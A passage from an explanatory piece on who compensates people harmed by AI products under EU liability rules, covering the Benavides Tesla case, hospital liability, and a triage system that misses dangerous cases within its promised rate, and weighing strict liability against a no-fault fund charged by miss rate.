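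Under these rules, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else also contributed to the harm. If the court in *Benavides* had applied them and found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages. Services Australia would have received nothing for the Medicare break-in, because the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, not the copying of government files.

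The directive is aimed at manufacturers. A hospital that substantially modifies the software also becomes liable under the directive, but otherwise a family that blames the hospital has to rely on national law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a companion directive meant to make fault-based claims easier in AI cases.

Some families will still get no compensation. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Suppose the provider promised that the system would miss fewer than 5% of dangerous cases, and it misses 4%. A court could reasonably find that the system is not defective, even though it missed the man in the waiting room. Nobody would be at fault, and his family would bear the loss from a policy that benefits most patients.

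Ulgen argues for combining precautionary limits on AI with strict liability, and rejects a permissive approach that would leave society to bear the harm. Strict liability for every miss, whether or not the system was defective, would cover this family, though it might also drive useful systems off the market. Another possibility is a no-fault fund like New Zealand's, which compensates people injured by medical treatment regardless of who was to blame. If taxpayers paid for the fund, the provider would have less reason to reduce its misses, so it would be better to charge providers according to how many dangerous cases their systems miss. Because providers would then have a reason to underreport misses, someone else would have to count them.
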